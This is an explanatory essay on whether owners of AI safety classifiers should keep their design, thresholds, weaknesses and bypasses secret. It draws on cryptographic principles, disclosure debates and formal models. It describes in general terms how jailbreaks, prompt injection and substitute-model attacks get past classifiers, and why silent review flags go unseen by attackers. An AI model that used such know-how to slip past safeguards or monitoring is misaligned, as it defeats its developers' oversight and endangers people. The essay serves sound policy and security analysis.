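# Secrecy, disclosure and layered defence in safety classifiers

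## What a safety classifier is and what can be kept secret about it

A safety classifier is an automated system that labels content as allowed or harmful, so that its owner can block, report or review the harmful part. The content might be a photograph uploaded to a storage service or a question typed to an AI model. Some classifiers only compare each upload with a list of abuse images that investigators have already identified. Others are AI systems that can label text or pictures nobody has seen before. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an announcement from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes classifiers of this second kind as smaller AI systems that run during a conversation and detect potentially harmful requests or outputs. Anthropic runs them on every user request to its Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 models. When one triggers, a less capable model may answer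 instead. A few kinds of request, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no answer.

Owners often keep a classifier's design and known weaknesses secret, arguing that publishing them would help people get harmful content past it. Security engineers have a long-standing rule against depending on such secrecy. How far the rule applies to classifiers depends on how they work and which information the owner wants to hide.

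### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers work in two steps. The first gives the content a score for how strongly it resembles harmful content. An AI classifier learns to produce this score from labelled examples, and the score is usually something like a probability between 0 and 1. An image matcher computes a perceptual hash, a short code that is similar for similar-looking images. Its score is the distance between that code and the nearest code in a database of known images. The second step compares the score with a threshold that the owner has chosen. For example, the owner might block everything that scores above 0.8, or treat two images as the same if their codes differ in fewer than a set number of places.

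Harmless and harmful items overlap in their scores. A nurse's blunt question about a poison can easily score higher than a poisoner's careful one. Any threshold therefore puts some harmless items and some harmful ones on the wrong side. The false positive rate is the share of harmless content that the classifier wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful content that it misses. Lowering the threshold blocks items that scored just below it, both harmful and harmless, so the false negative rate falls or stays the same while the false positive rate rises or stays the same.

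Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this band of requests a safety margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch and accepted that this would frustrate users.

Error rates can look better than they are because harmful content is usually rare. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector in which Claude gives a short safety assessment of each conversation just after responding. On Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. The table applies those two rates to a million conversations, using invented proportions of harmful conversations.

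| Harmful conversations per million | Caught | Missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1 in 100) | 7,800 | 2,200 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 1,000 (1 in 1,000) | 780 | 220 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 100 (1 in 10,000) | 78 | 22 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but in the middle one about thirteen flags in fourteen are mistakes. Now suppose the owner lowers the threshold, so that the detector catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones (again, invented figures). In the middle row, it would catch 120 more harmful conversations and flag 19,980 more harmless ones, or about 167 extra false alarms per extra catch. That could be a good trade if a flag only moves a conversation up a reviewer's queue, and a terrible one if it cuts off a paying customer. The detector that Zhang and colleagues describe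 produces a priority score for human review, and it does better on high-priority conversations, flagging 94% of them.

Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which can also be wrong. Published error rates often have this problem. Nobody has a complete list of the harmful items in real traffic, so the owner has to choose an imperfect reference to calculate an error rate.

Developers can also change the errors by improving the classifier instead of moving the threshold. A better classifier separates the two groups more cleanly and can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate safeguarded from allowed content, and retrained the classifier on new data based on it.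 In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic gave no figure for false negatives, saying only that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

### What an owner can hide or publish

"Keeping the classifier secret" can mean at least seven things, and people who disagree about one may well agree about another.

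- The written policy, meaning the rules on what counts as harmful. Users need some version of it to know what they may do, and an attacker could guess most of it anyway. What remains in dispute is mainly the detail on borderline cases.
- The design: what kind of system it is, whether it checks requests, outputs or both, how the owner trained it, and which other safeguards surround it. This comes closest to what cryptographers mean by "the system" in the principles below.
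- The model weights (the learned numbers that fix an AI classifier's behaviour) or the hash database. Anyone with a full working copy can test inputs in private for as long as they like, and the owner cannot take the copy back.
- The threshold. This is a single number that the owner can change in a minute. An attacker who can send many inputs and watch the results can also estimate it.
- The measured error rates. An overall rate gives an attacker little to work with, while customers and regulators can hardly assess the classifier without it. A breakdown by type of content is more delicate, since it shows where the classifier is weakest.
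- The known kinds of weakness, for example that a classifier does worse in some languages or on cropped pictures. This is probably the hardest item to settle. Outside researchers need such information to build something better, and it narrows an attacker's search.
- A specific working bypass, that is, an input or technique that gets harmful content past the classifier. Anyone who reads it can use it the same day.

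A jailbreak is a way of bypassing an AI model's safeguards. Jailbreaks vary greatly in what they unlock, so the effect of publishing one depends on its type. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets a user into the safety margin or a little beyond, and narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

The argument over disclosing a specific bypass is mostly about timing. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) distinguishes full disclosure, where the finder tells everyone everything at once, from coordinated disclosure, where the finder first tells the owner privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. It reports that security researchers widely believe disclosure should happen in stages and eventually include some form of public disclosure.

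What the owner discloses also determines which kind of attacker the classifier faces. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's internals, such as its weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the responses. Publishing the weights gives any attacker white-box access, whereas publishing the policy or an overall error rate leaves an attacker's access mostly unchanged.

An owner can even hide the fact that a classifier has acted. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the 319-page system card (the developer's report on the model's safety) that the model would quietly give weaker help with requests related to cutting-edge AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and that affected users would not be notified. Anthropic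 had therefore disclosed the safeguard while concealing each use of it. Researchers and developers protested within hours, and the company apologised and made the safeguard visible. Such concealment makes it harder for a black-box attacker to tell which attempts have failed, but honest users lose the same information, and with it the chance to notice a false positive and complain.

### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and open design

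The rule against relying on secrecy comes from cryptography. In *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not need secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and everything else "should be considered public knowledge". A key is a short secret value, such as a number or a phrase, that sets how the cipher scrambles a particular message.

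People quote the second requirement much more often than the third, under which correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that readers often forget the third requirement and how it interacts with the second. An army can tolerate losing its cipher machine because it can pick a new key that evening.

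In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon built the same idea into a formal theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used". Shannon expected readers to call this unrealistic and gave two replies. First, the assumption is weaker than it looks, because if an interceptor does not know which of three types of cipher produced a message, the choice of type becomes part of the key. Keeping the type secret adds little protection, since it gives the interceptor at most three times as many possible keys to try as the type with the most keys, and a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another already has about 4 × 10²⁶. Second, the assumption is pessimistic "and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out.

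In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied Kerckhoffs's principle to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their principle of open design is that the design of a protection mechanism should not be secret. This goes further than Kerckhoffs, because a designer can assume that the enemy has the plans and still keep them secret. Much of the confusion about "no security through obscurity" comes from not distinguishing between designing a system on that assumption and publishing the design.

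Hardly anyone in security objects to secrecy as such. Hall and colleagues concede that the intuition behind it is technically correct, since an engineer who builds in every good protection and then also conceals the design may well make an attacker's job harder. CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from a security research centre at Purdue University by one of the people who popularised the slogan, goes further and grants that obscurity "actually works in many cases". It makes attackers do more work, and their extra probing may expose them. The post warns against secrecy as the primary protection because such a system is brittle and has little or nothing left once the secret is out. Here, security through obscurity means relying on the secrecy of a system's design or flaws as a main protection. The test of whether an owner is doing this is what would still stand in an attacker's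 way if the secret leaked.

The CERIAS post recommends building systems with several levels of protection, so that the owner can tolerate even a disclosed flaw until it is repaired. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means arranging different safeguards so that the failure of one does not defeat the whole system. Anthropic applies this to Fable 5 by using classifiers, training the model itself to decline dangerous requests, and analysing patterns of misuse after the fact.

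### The missing key

Every version of the principle allows one secret, the key, and makes security depend entirely on it. *Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than algorithms. People can use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage when one leaks. Designers can also calculate how hard it would be to guess a randomly generated key, but nobody can calculate this for an algorithm.

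An ordinary classifier has nothing that fits this description. The threshold is easy to change, but it is one number and probing can reveal it. The weights are a better candidate, since there may be billions of them and training usually starts from random values, but replacing them means retraining the classifier. Changing a cipher key makes the old key useless for new messages, whereas a retrained classifier may repeat many of the old mistakes. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, notes that different machine-learning models often share a large part of their errors. An attacker can therefore query a hidden classifier, train a substitute on its answers, find inputs that fool the substitute, and expect many of them to work on the original.

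Shannon's theory has a place for systems like this. A cipher with only one possible key is what he calls a degenerate case: it has no secrecy at all, because the enemy and the intended reader possess the same information. A fully published classifier without a key is in a similar position, in that the attacker can compute exactly what the owner's machine will compute. (Some researchers have tried to supply the missing key, with classifiers whose behaviour depends on a secret random value.)

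None of this makes the hidden design safe. Papernot, who applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to machine learning, concludes that a secret design brings quite limited gains. Attackers can use substitute models, an insider can leak the model, and someone who owns a device that runs it can take the software apart. So Shannon's forecast that the enemy will find out the system seems to hold about as well for classifiers as for ciphers, but classifiers lack Kerckhoffs's remedy of quickly changing the key.

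Classifiers also make errors when nobody is attacking them, whereas a sound cipher used with the right key always returns the right message. A classifier learns from examples, and its builders typically assume that the content it will process resembles those examples. Papernot points out that an adversary deliberately looks for content that does not. A cryptographer can publish a design hoping it has no serious flaw, but the owner of a classifier knows before publishing that it will let some harmful inputs through. What remains uncertain is how easily someone can find them.

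Hall and colleagues, who generally favour transparency, see a related difference. Developers optimise AI systems for measurable targets, and people who know a target can game it, so disclosure can make the system less useful for its purpose. They know of no good analogue in security research. They add that an outsider who studies a system with its targets redacted will have a seriously incomplete picture of it.

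Classifiers are also harder to repair fully than ordinary software. A programmer who finds a missing check in ordinary software can often add it and close the hole for good. After a report of one bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The company thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. Coordinated disclosure relies on a repair being ready when the waiting period ends. By then, a classifier's owner may have blocked the reported technique and accepted more false positives, but still be unable to rule out a close variant.

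## The arguments for secrecy and for disclosure

### The case for secrecy

The case for keeping a classifier's workings secret starts from this difficulty with repairs. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Publishing how a classifier works, or where it fails, makes a bypass cheaper to find.
2. The owner can repair the published weaknesses only slowly and partly, if at all.
3. Attackers therefore gain more from publication than defenders do, so the owner should not publish.

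The argument has two gaps. Publication only helps attackers who did not already have the information, and defenders might use the information for something other than repairs. Most of the serious disagreement is about these points.

People whose job is to catch rule-breakers have long reasoned that disclosing their methods would help people evade them. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2019) collected examples in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, although they think the argument is overused. The US tax authority keeps secret both the formula that scores tax returns for audit and the scores themselves. An FBI official stated in an affidavit that discussing the bureau's phone-tracking equipment in court could help suspects develop countermeasures. Reddit published the code of its discussion site but held back the part that protects its voting system from automated accounts.

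A 2026 post on an AI safety forum applies the same reasoning to AI developers. Its author, who spent five years catching malicious advertisers, objects to Anthropic's plan to publish risk reports every three to six months. The reports would describe how the company gathers evidence, which thresholds concern it and how it escalates a problem, and the author says fraud investigators would never tell their targets such things. Cryptography can survive publication because the mathematics holds whatever the enemy knows, but the author thinks AI safeguards are more like counterintelligence and malware defence, where defenders depend on knowing things that attackers do not. The author also worries that future AI models could learn about the systems that monitor them from their training data. The post proposes sharing details only with vetted organisations under enforceable confidentiality agreements,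 which the author admits would somewhat reduce public accountability. The argument rests on professional experience and analogy, and the post gives no case of anyone exploiting a published risk report.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue more carefully and offer some evidence about detectors. They observe that knowledge of a defence can sometimes help an attacker, since a detector's design also shows an evader what to avoid. One of their examples is Grover, an AI model that University of Washington researchers built to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. After the researchers removed the articles their detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector had trained on many articles like them. Anyone with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way, which Shevlane and Dafoe count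 as a reason not to make detectors freely available. This is a good reason to withhold a working copy, but it has little bearing on whether to publish, say, an error rate.

### The security consensus and its evidence

Most computer security researchers now think that hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued this in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Bruce Schneier went further in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), calling public scrutiny the only reliable way to improve security. Hall and colleagues recommend that AI researchers learn from this tradition.

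None of these texts contains much measurement. Bellovin and Bush appeal to the history of cryptography and to one incident involving the internet's naming system. Schneier recounts how software companies used to treat bug reports, without figures. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial part of the consensus is folklore and institutional memory, with few written records. Other researchers have since measured how disclosure affects software repairs, but the consensus formed before most of that work. Decades of experience among people who build and break systems should count for a lot, but that experience is mostly with ciphers and software, so each reason behind the consensus should be checked separately for classifiers.

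### Scrutiny and repair

The oldest argument for disclosure is that outsiders find flaws the designers missed. Bellovin and Bush say that cryptography has shown this "time and time again". Hall and colleagues describe competitions at NIST, the US standards agency, that require a full public description of every candidate cipher and let anyone try to break it. They also cite Schneier's caveat that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

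Outsiders also find bypasses of classifiers, although no amount of testing will remove every error. They can find kinds of weakness that the owner had not thought of, and independently estimate how much work a bypass takes. The owner can get both benefits without publishing everything, for example by paying outsiders to report flaws privately (a "bug bounty"). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* covers a joint statement from two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute. They thought that new bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could help in the way that vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software.

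Private testing lets the owner decide who examines the system. Hall and colleagues note that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that some developers have told researchers to redact their findings. The owners of some image matchers, such as PhotoDNA, have also kept the design confidential.

Schneier's main argument is that a company has little reason to spend money repairing a flaw in its product until the flaw becomes embarrassing, because the flaw mostly hurts the people who use the product. In his account, researchers first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored the reports. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and companies called the flaws "theoretical". Companies started making repairs only when researchers published complete details. Coordinated disclosure came later, and Schneier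 thinks it works only as long as the company knows that publication will follow.

This argument may apply even more strongly to safety classifiers. A missed item often harms people who are not customers, such as a child in an abuse image or the victim of a poisoning that a chatbot helped to plan. They can't switch to a competitor, and the user who got the item through is unlikely to complain, so publicity might be one of the few pressures on the owner.

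Pressure from disclosure only helps if the owner can act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. If so, the general claim that owners cannot repair classifiers looks too strong, even if the repairs are partial. They think the real obstacle is that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report a jailbreak. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36% of 264 AI companies offered no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

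Publicity about missed items alone could push an owner towards a worse classifier, a complication that Schneier did not have to consider. A software patch usually causes users little trouble, whereas an embarrassed owner can always make a classifier look safer by blocking more. The classifier then blocks more harmless requests, which gets much less press coverage than a spectacular jailbreak. Publishing false positive rates beside the misses would at least make this overblocking visible.

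### Judging risk, and the chance of a leak

Another reason for disclosure is that people need information to protect themselves. Schneier (2008) argues in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* that companies design security only as good as their customers know to ask for, and that vendors make inflated claims when researchers must stay silent. He approvingly quotes a Dutch court that blamed the harm to the chip maker NXP on its sale of a flawed chip rather than on the researchers' article about the flaw.

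The case for disclosing information about a classifier depends partly on who would use it. A school choosing a content filter can compare error rates, a company building a product on an AI model can add its own checks where the model's classifier is weak, and a regulator can ask for evidence. None of them needs a working bypass. A member of the public who might suffer from someone else's misuse of an AI model can do almost nothing with this information or with a bypass. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that the slogan "let the users decide for themselves" stops being empowering when it leaves people with a problem that has no good solution.

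The last reason is that secrets get out. Schneier argues that suppressing a finding protects people only if attackers do no research, nobody else finds the same flaw and nothing leaks, and he thinks all three assumptions are false. Bellovin and Bush add that people in parts of the hacker subculture gain status by sharing flaws, so knowledge spreads quickly among attackers while professionals keep quiet. They cite a weakness in the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, to show that attackers can know about a problem long before most defenders do. They think the secrecy probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection for the system.

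Some secrets about a classifier are much easier for attackers to discover than others. An attacker can estimate a threshold by probing, but can't easily work out how often staff review flagged conversations. The risk of a leak is mainly a reason for the owner to plan for exposure, not to publish, because a secret that will probably leak next year may still be useful this year. Its usefulness depends on how much the owner can fix before it leaks.

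### When publication favours the attacker

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to compare these considerations. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether attackers can use it. They also ask whether defenders already had the knowledge, how many more people would start working on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

They conclude that publication makes the most difference to attackers of middling skill, who can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. Which attackers fall into this group depends on what the publication contains. A general description of a weakness helps only those who can turn it into a bypass, whereas a string of text that already bypasses the classifier helps nearly anyone who can copy and paste. Experts gain little from the string because they could have found one themselves.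 This is a good reason to treat the description and the string differently, even when both concern the same weakness.

Their framework also explains why software companies and locksmiths have different customs about disclosure. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates carry the patch to users. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a weakness that let the holder of one ordinary key obtain the master key to a building. The researcher acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Any replacement locks would also have had to be installed by hand. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.

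Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits. In one of their examples, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting familiar voices.

That reason does not fit most safety classifiers. When a classifier runs on its owner's servers, the owner can replace it and protect every user at once, much as with a website. Repairing it completely is harder, and in this respect a bypass is closer to the master-key problem than to a software flaw. If the classifier runs on other people's devices, the owner may struggle both to distribute a repair and to make it complete. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that flaws in machine-learning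 systems are often harder to identify precisely than software flaws, yet can be easy to exploit. This also makes it hard for an owner to tell when a repair is complete.

Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion by Sam Marks, drawing on the writer Jeff Kaufman, that AI might be better compared with biosecurity than with computer security, because vulnerabilities in both AI and biosecurity are hard to fix. If so, stricter publication norms might make sense for AI too.

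Disclosure can help defenders even when a flaw has no complete repair, because they learn not to rely on the flawed protection. Hall and colleagues describe what happened with anonymised data. Companies and public bodies released records such as film-viewing histories and census data after removing people's names. Others had already voiced doubts, but organisations took the risk more seriously only after researchers demonstrated that they could identify people in the released data. No anonymisation technique proved perfect under scrutiny. Organisations became less willing to release sensitive data, and researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical method for reasoning about how much a release reveals about any one person.

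The same could happen with classifiers. A company that learns its filter misses a certain kind of request might restrict who can use the most dangerous functions, or have a person check them. The argument for secrecy assumes that defenders can respond to a disclosed flaw only by repairing it, which seems to be its biggest weakness. The possibility of other responses also counts against very cautious disclosure, since vague warnings persuaded neither the data publishers nor Schneier's software companies.

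### Does the fear of gaming justify secrecy?

Cofone and Strandburg study algorithms that make decisions about people, for example on loans, parole or jobs. Owners often refuse to explain these algorithms because people would "game" them, meaning that they would change what the algorithm measures without changing what it is supposed to find out. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming only if all of the following hold:

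- The algorithm relies on proxies that are only loosely tied to what the owner wants to know.
- The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
- Changing those features is worth the cost.
- The change improves the result without making the person any more deserving of it.

Many algorithms fail at least one of these tests. Applicants can't game a rule about their height. A prisoner who finds work and leaves a gang to get a better parole score has probably become less dangerous, which is what the parole board wanted.

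Cofone and Strandburg's framework is meant to counter exaggerated claims about gaming, but the worry mostly holds for safety classifiers. The wording of a request is a loose proxy for its purpose, and the person who types it controls every word, whereas a loan applicant can't rewrite a credit history. Rewording a request for a weapon recipe is easy and makes it no less harmful. Cofone and Strandburg point out that gaming a machine-learning system may require many coordinated changes, because it combines many features in complicated ways, but this is less reassuring when an attacker can automate the attempts and see the result of each one.

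Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure can be partial, and that it makes an algorithm gameable only if it shows people a feasible way to get a better result. They think owners should generally disclose what an algorithm tries to predict, and can often say where its training data came from. For a safety classifier, that would cover the written policy and the sources of its examples, but not the weights or a collection of harmful requests that the classifier missed. An overall error rate seems as safe to disclose as the policy and sources.

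They also argue that "gaming" sometimes corrects the algorithm's mistakes. Suppose a classifier blocks a nurse's question about a fatal dose, and the nurse reads the published policy and adds the clinical context. This is gaming, because the nurse changed the input to get a better result, but everyone is better off. Hiding the policy to stop poisoners would also keep the nurse from learning what context to add.

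Cofone and Strandburg warn that owners can use the threat of gaming as an excuse to hide bias, careless work or a weak proxy. An owner with a weak proxy could instead look for a stronger one. An employer who screens programmers by their magazine subscriptions has good reason to keep the criterion secret, but one who screens them by their grades in programming courses can announce it and may get better applicants. Stronger proxies are harder to find for safety classifiers, because a stranger's purpose is hard to verify from text alone. Where an owner can verify a requirement, such as that an account belongs to a hospital, publishing it would do little harm.

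### The dispute over prompt-injection strings

These arguments came up in November 2025 in a dispute over publishing prompt injection attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in the material that an AI system processes, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. Companies hire "red teams" to attack their systems in this way before criminals do, and some red teams publish libraries of the strings they use. Disesdi Susanna Cox criticised this practice in *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem*, and the security specialist Daniel Miessler replied the same day in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*. Miessler (2025) summed up the disagreement as whether such strings are more like zero-days, which are software flaws with no patch yet, or Metasploit modules. Metasploit is a public toolkit of ready-made attacks, and people once objected to its release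 on similar grounds.

Cox argues that these attacks have no patch, because hardening a system against one string, or even 50,000, leaves a nearly infinite number of variants. An attacker can take a published string and keep altering it until a variant works, so a red team that publishes its test strings endangers every client it has had.

Miessler accepts that no defence will be complete but still argues for disclosure, because defenders build better protections when they know how real attacks work. Miessler counts a reduction of 50–90% as significant. Capable attackers already know how to combine and vary strings automatically, and improving AI models keep making this easier. Miessler adds that careful testers may share a technique or its category, but do not publish the specific strings that worked against a customer.

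The figure of 50–90% is an illustration, not a measurement, and the benefit of such a reduction depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose a string works half the time and a defence cuts this by 90%, to 5%. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three tries falls from about 88% to about 14%. With fifty tries, it is still about 92%. Partial mitigation therefore helps a lot if something else limits or detects repeated attempts, but rather little otherwise.

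Miessler's claim that attackers already know the techniques has some force, but it applies to skilled attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging publication only by its effect on the most capable wrongdoers. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway, and suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Adding one string to a large public library may change nothing, but the whole library helps beginners. It also helps the many small firms that are adding AI to their products and know little about such attacks. So the dispute depends partly on whether inexperienced attackers or inexperienced defenders gain more. Neither Cox nor Miessler has good evidence on this. Miessler had an AI system research the net effect of publishing offensive tools and reports mixed results that leaned towards defenders, which are weak grounds for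 placing the burden of proof on Cox.

The comparison with zero-days also supports only temporary secrecy. Security researchers hold back a zero-day for a limited time because they expect a patch. If prompt injection never gets one, waiting for a patch would mean holding back every string forever. Cox may be right about the strings, but would need a separate argument for permanent secrecy about techniques.

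### Where the two sides agree

The two sides are closer on working bypasses than their slogans suggest. Bellovin and Bush support giving the manufacturer a short early warning and time to test a patch. Schneier also calls this a good idea, but he wants it backed by the threat of full disclosure. Miessler and his colleagues keep private the strings that worked on their clients. Few people in this debate would defend publishing a working bypass before the owner has had a chance to respond, except perhaps when the owner ignores the report.

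Few people defend pretending that a classifier has no weaknesses, either. Cox acknowledges that prompt injection has no complete fix, and the forum post's author wants vetted outsiders to see the details of Anthropic's safeguards. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether anyone beyond a vetted group should see the material in between, such as which languages a classifier handles badly or what triggers a human review.

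## Formal models of openness and secrecy

Some researchers have tried to model the dispute over secrecy mathematically. Most of their models concern ordinary software, and one concerns bank loans. These models can't show how much the owner of a safety classifier should publish, but they make each side's assumptions explicit enough to check.

### Anderson's tie

Ross Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) showed that under standard assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. The argument starts from reliability growth theory, which describes how software improves as testers find and remove its bugs. Testers find the obvious bugs first, and each further bug takes longer to find. After t hours of testing, a large system fails at a rate of roughly K/t, where K is a constant set by the code's initial quality. If K is 1, a system needs about 10,000 hours of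 testing before it averages 10,000 hours between failures. The same formula applies to security flaws if a failure is defined as someone finding a flaw.

Now suppose that closing a system makes every flaw λ times harder to find. This slows testers as well as attackers, so t hours of testing remove only as many flaws as t/λ hours would have removed from an open system. Someone with full access would therefore find the remaining flaws at a rate of λK/t. An attacker without full access works λ times more slowly, so the actual rate is K/t, the same as for the open system.

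For example, suppose λ is 5. Testers spend 10,000 hours on a closed system, which is worth 2,000 hours with full access. An attacker with full access would then need about 2,000 hours to find a flaw, but an attacker without it needs five times as long, or about 10,000 hours. If the system had been open all along, the testers' hours would have been worth five times as much, and the attacker would still have needed about 10,000 hours.

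An owner can gain an advantage over attackers by testing with full access and then hiding the design from everyone else, which lowers the attacker's rate to K/(λt). Anderson thought this advantage would soon fade for commercial software. A few dozen insiders might test a product for a year, but tens of thousands of outsiders then try it without seeing the code, and their combined effort outweighs the insiders' even if λ is 100.

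This reply looks weaker for classifiers. People who use a word processor run into its bugs, but honest users of an AI model rarely type the requests that would reveal a miss. They run into false positives, but otherwise do little of the testing that the reply depends on. An owner who tests thoroughly in private might therefore keep most of the advantage. On the same formula, opening the system would leave the owner better off only if it attracted more than λ − 1 hours of well-meaning outside testing for every hour of the owner's own. With λ at 5, that means more than four hours.

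Anderson argued that open and closed systems are equally secure in ideal conditions, not necessarily in practice. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005) compares this result to a theorem that every well-behaved type of auction raises the same amount of money in ideal conditions. In practice, small differences in the rules for selling mobile-phone spectrum made huge differences to what governments earned. Such theorems are useful because they show which conditions to check. Anderson's result assumes that the system has enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that the owner fixes each one as soon as someone finds it.

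Classifiers have plenty of flaws, but they fit the other conditions badly:

- Owners rarely fix flaws at once. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time that customers reported them. A classifier's owner may never fix a flaw completely, and retraining can bring old mistakes back, whereas the proof assumes that no removed flaw returns.
- Flaws are often related. The processors that protect cash-machine PINs had an obscure design that attracted little outside attention for some 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the protection became largely ineffective. A universal jailbreak could expose a classifier in much the same way. Related flaws can help defenders too, since engineers can build tools against a whole family of them.
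- Attackers don't search at random. They concentrate on whatever looks promising, and they may be much more motivated than paid testers. When the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally put considerable energy into breaking the system.

Of Anderson's cases, the most worrying for classifiers is a system with a very large number of rare flaws. If a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on its own, an attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who works for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, or 0.1% of the total, and has almost no chance of having removed the one the attacker will use. A classifier that reads free text plausibly has this many flaws, because people can phrase a harmful request in so many ways. If so, fixing bypasses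 one by one achieves very little, whoever finds them. Outside scrutiny would help mainly when it led the owner to remove a whole family of bypasses.

### Secrets that wear out

Anderson's λ stays fixed, as if a secret kept its value forever. Peter Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, asked instead how quickly attackers use a secret up. Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, used the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may well catch the first trespasser. It won't catch someone who has already seen it, or anyone that person has told. Hiding therefore works best under three conditions:

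1. The attacker is attacking for the first time.
2. The attacker learns little from the attempt.
3. Attackers don't tell each other what they have learned.

Most computer systems fail to meet these conditions. Swire reports that attackers probed US military computers more than 10,000 times a month, at almost no cost or risk. Attackers could also buy or copy mass-market software, break as many copies as they liked and post the results online.

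Surveillance is an exception in Swire's model. A trespasser who falls into a pit learns where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing, so the camera works just as well the next time. Similarly, an attacker sees a safety classifier's refusal and can try different wording, but doesn't see a silent flag that sends the conversation to a human reviewer. The model therefore gives owners a fairly good reason to keep the triggers for human review secret, even if they publish the rules for what they block.

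Where the classifier runs also matters. In a 2004 exchange on a security mailing list, preserved in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this is not true when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. The owner of a hosted classifier can count attempts, slow them down and close accounts, which keeps each attack closer to a first attempt. This protection is limited by how hard it is to open a new account. Aitel's objection holds in full for a classifier that people can download.

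Swire's evidence on communication between attackers came from interviews with network security experts, who suggested that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed a script without understanding it and got stuck if a step failed. AI models that can repair a failed script have probably shortened this delay since 2001.

Swire also suggested ways for defenders to restore the conditions of a first attack. They can change passwords regularly, move the pits at random, or ship software in many slightly different versions so that an attack on one copy may fail on another. A classifier's owner could similarly rotate between several classifiers, but Papernot observed that different models share many of their errors, which limits the benefit of rotation.

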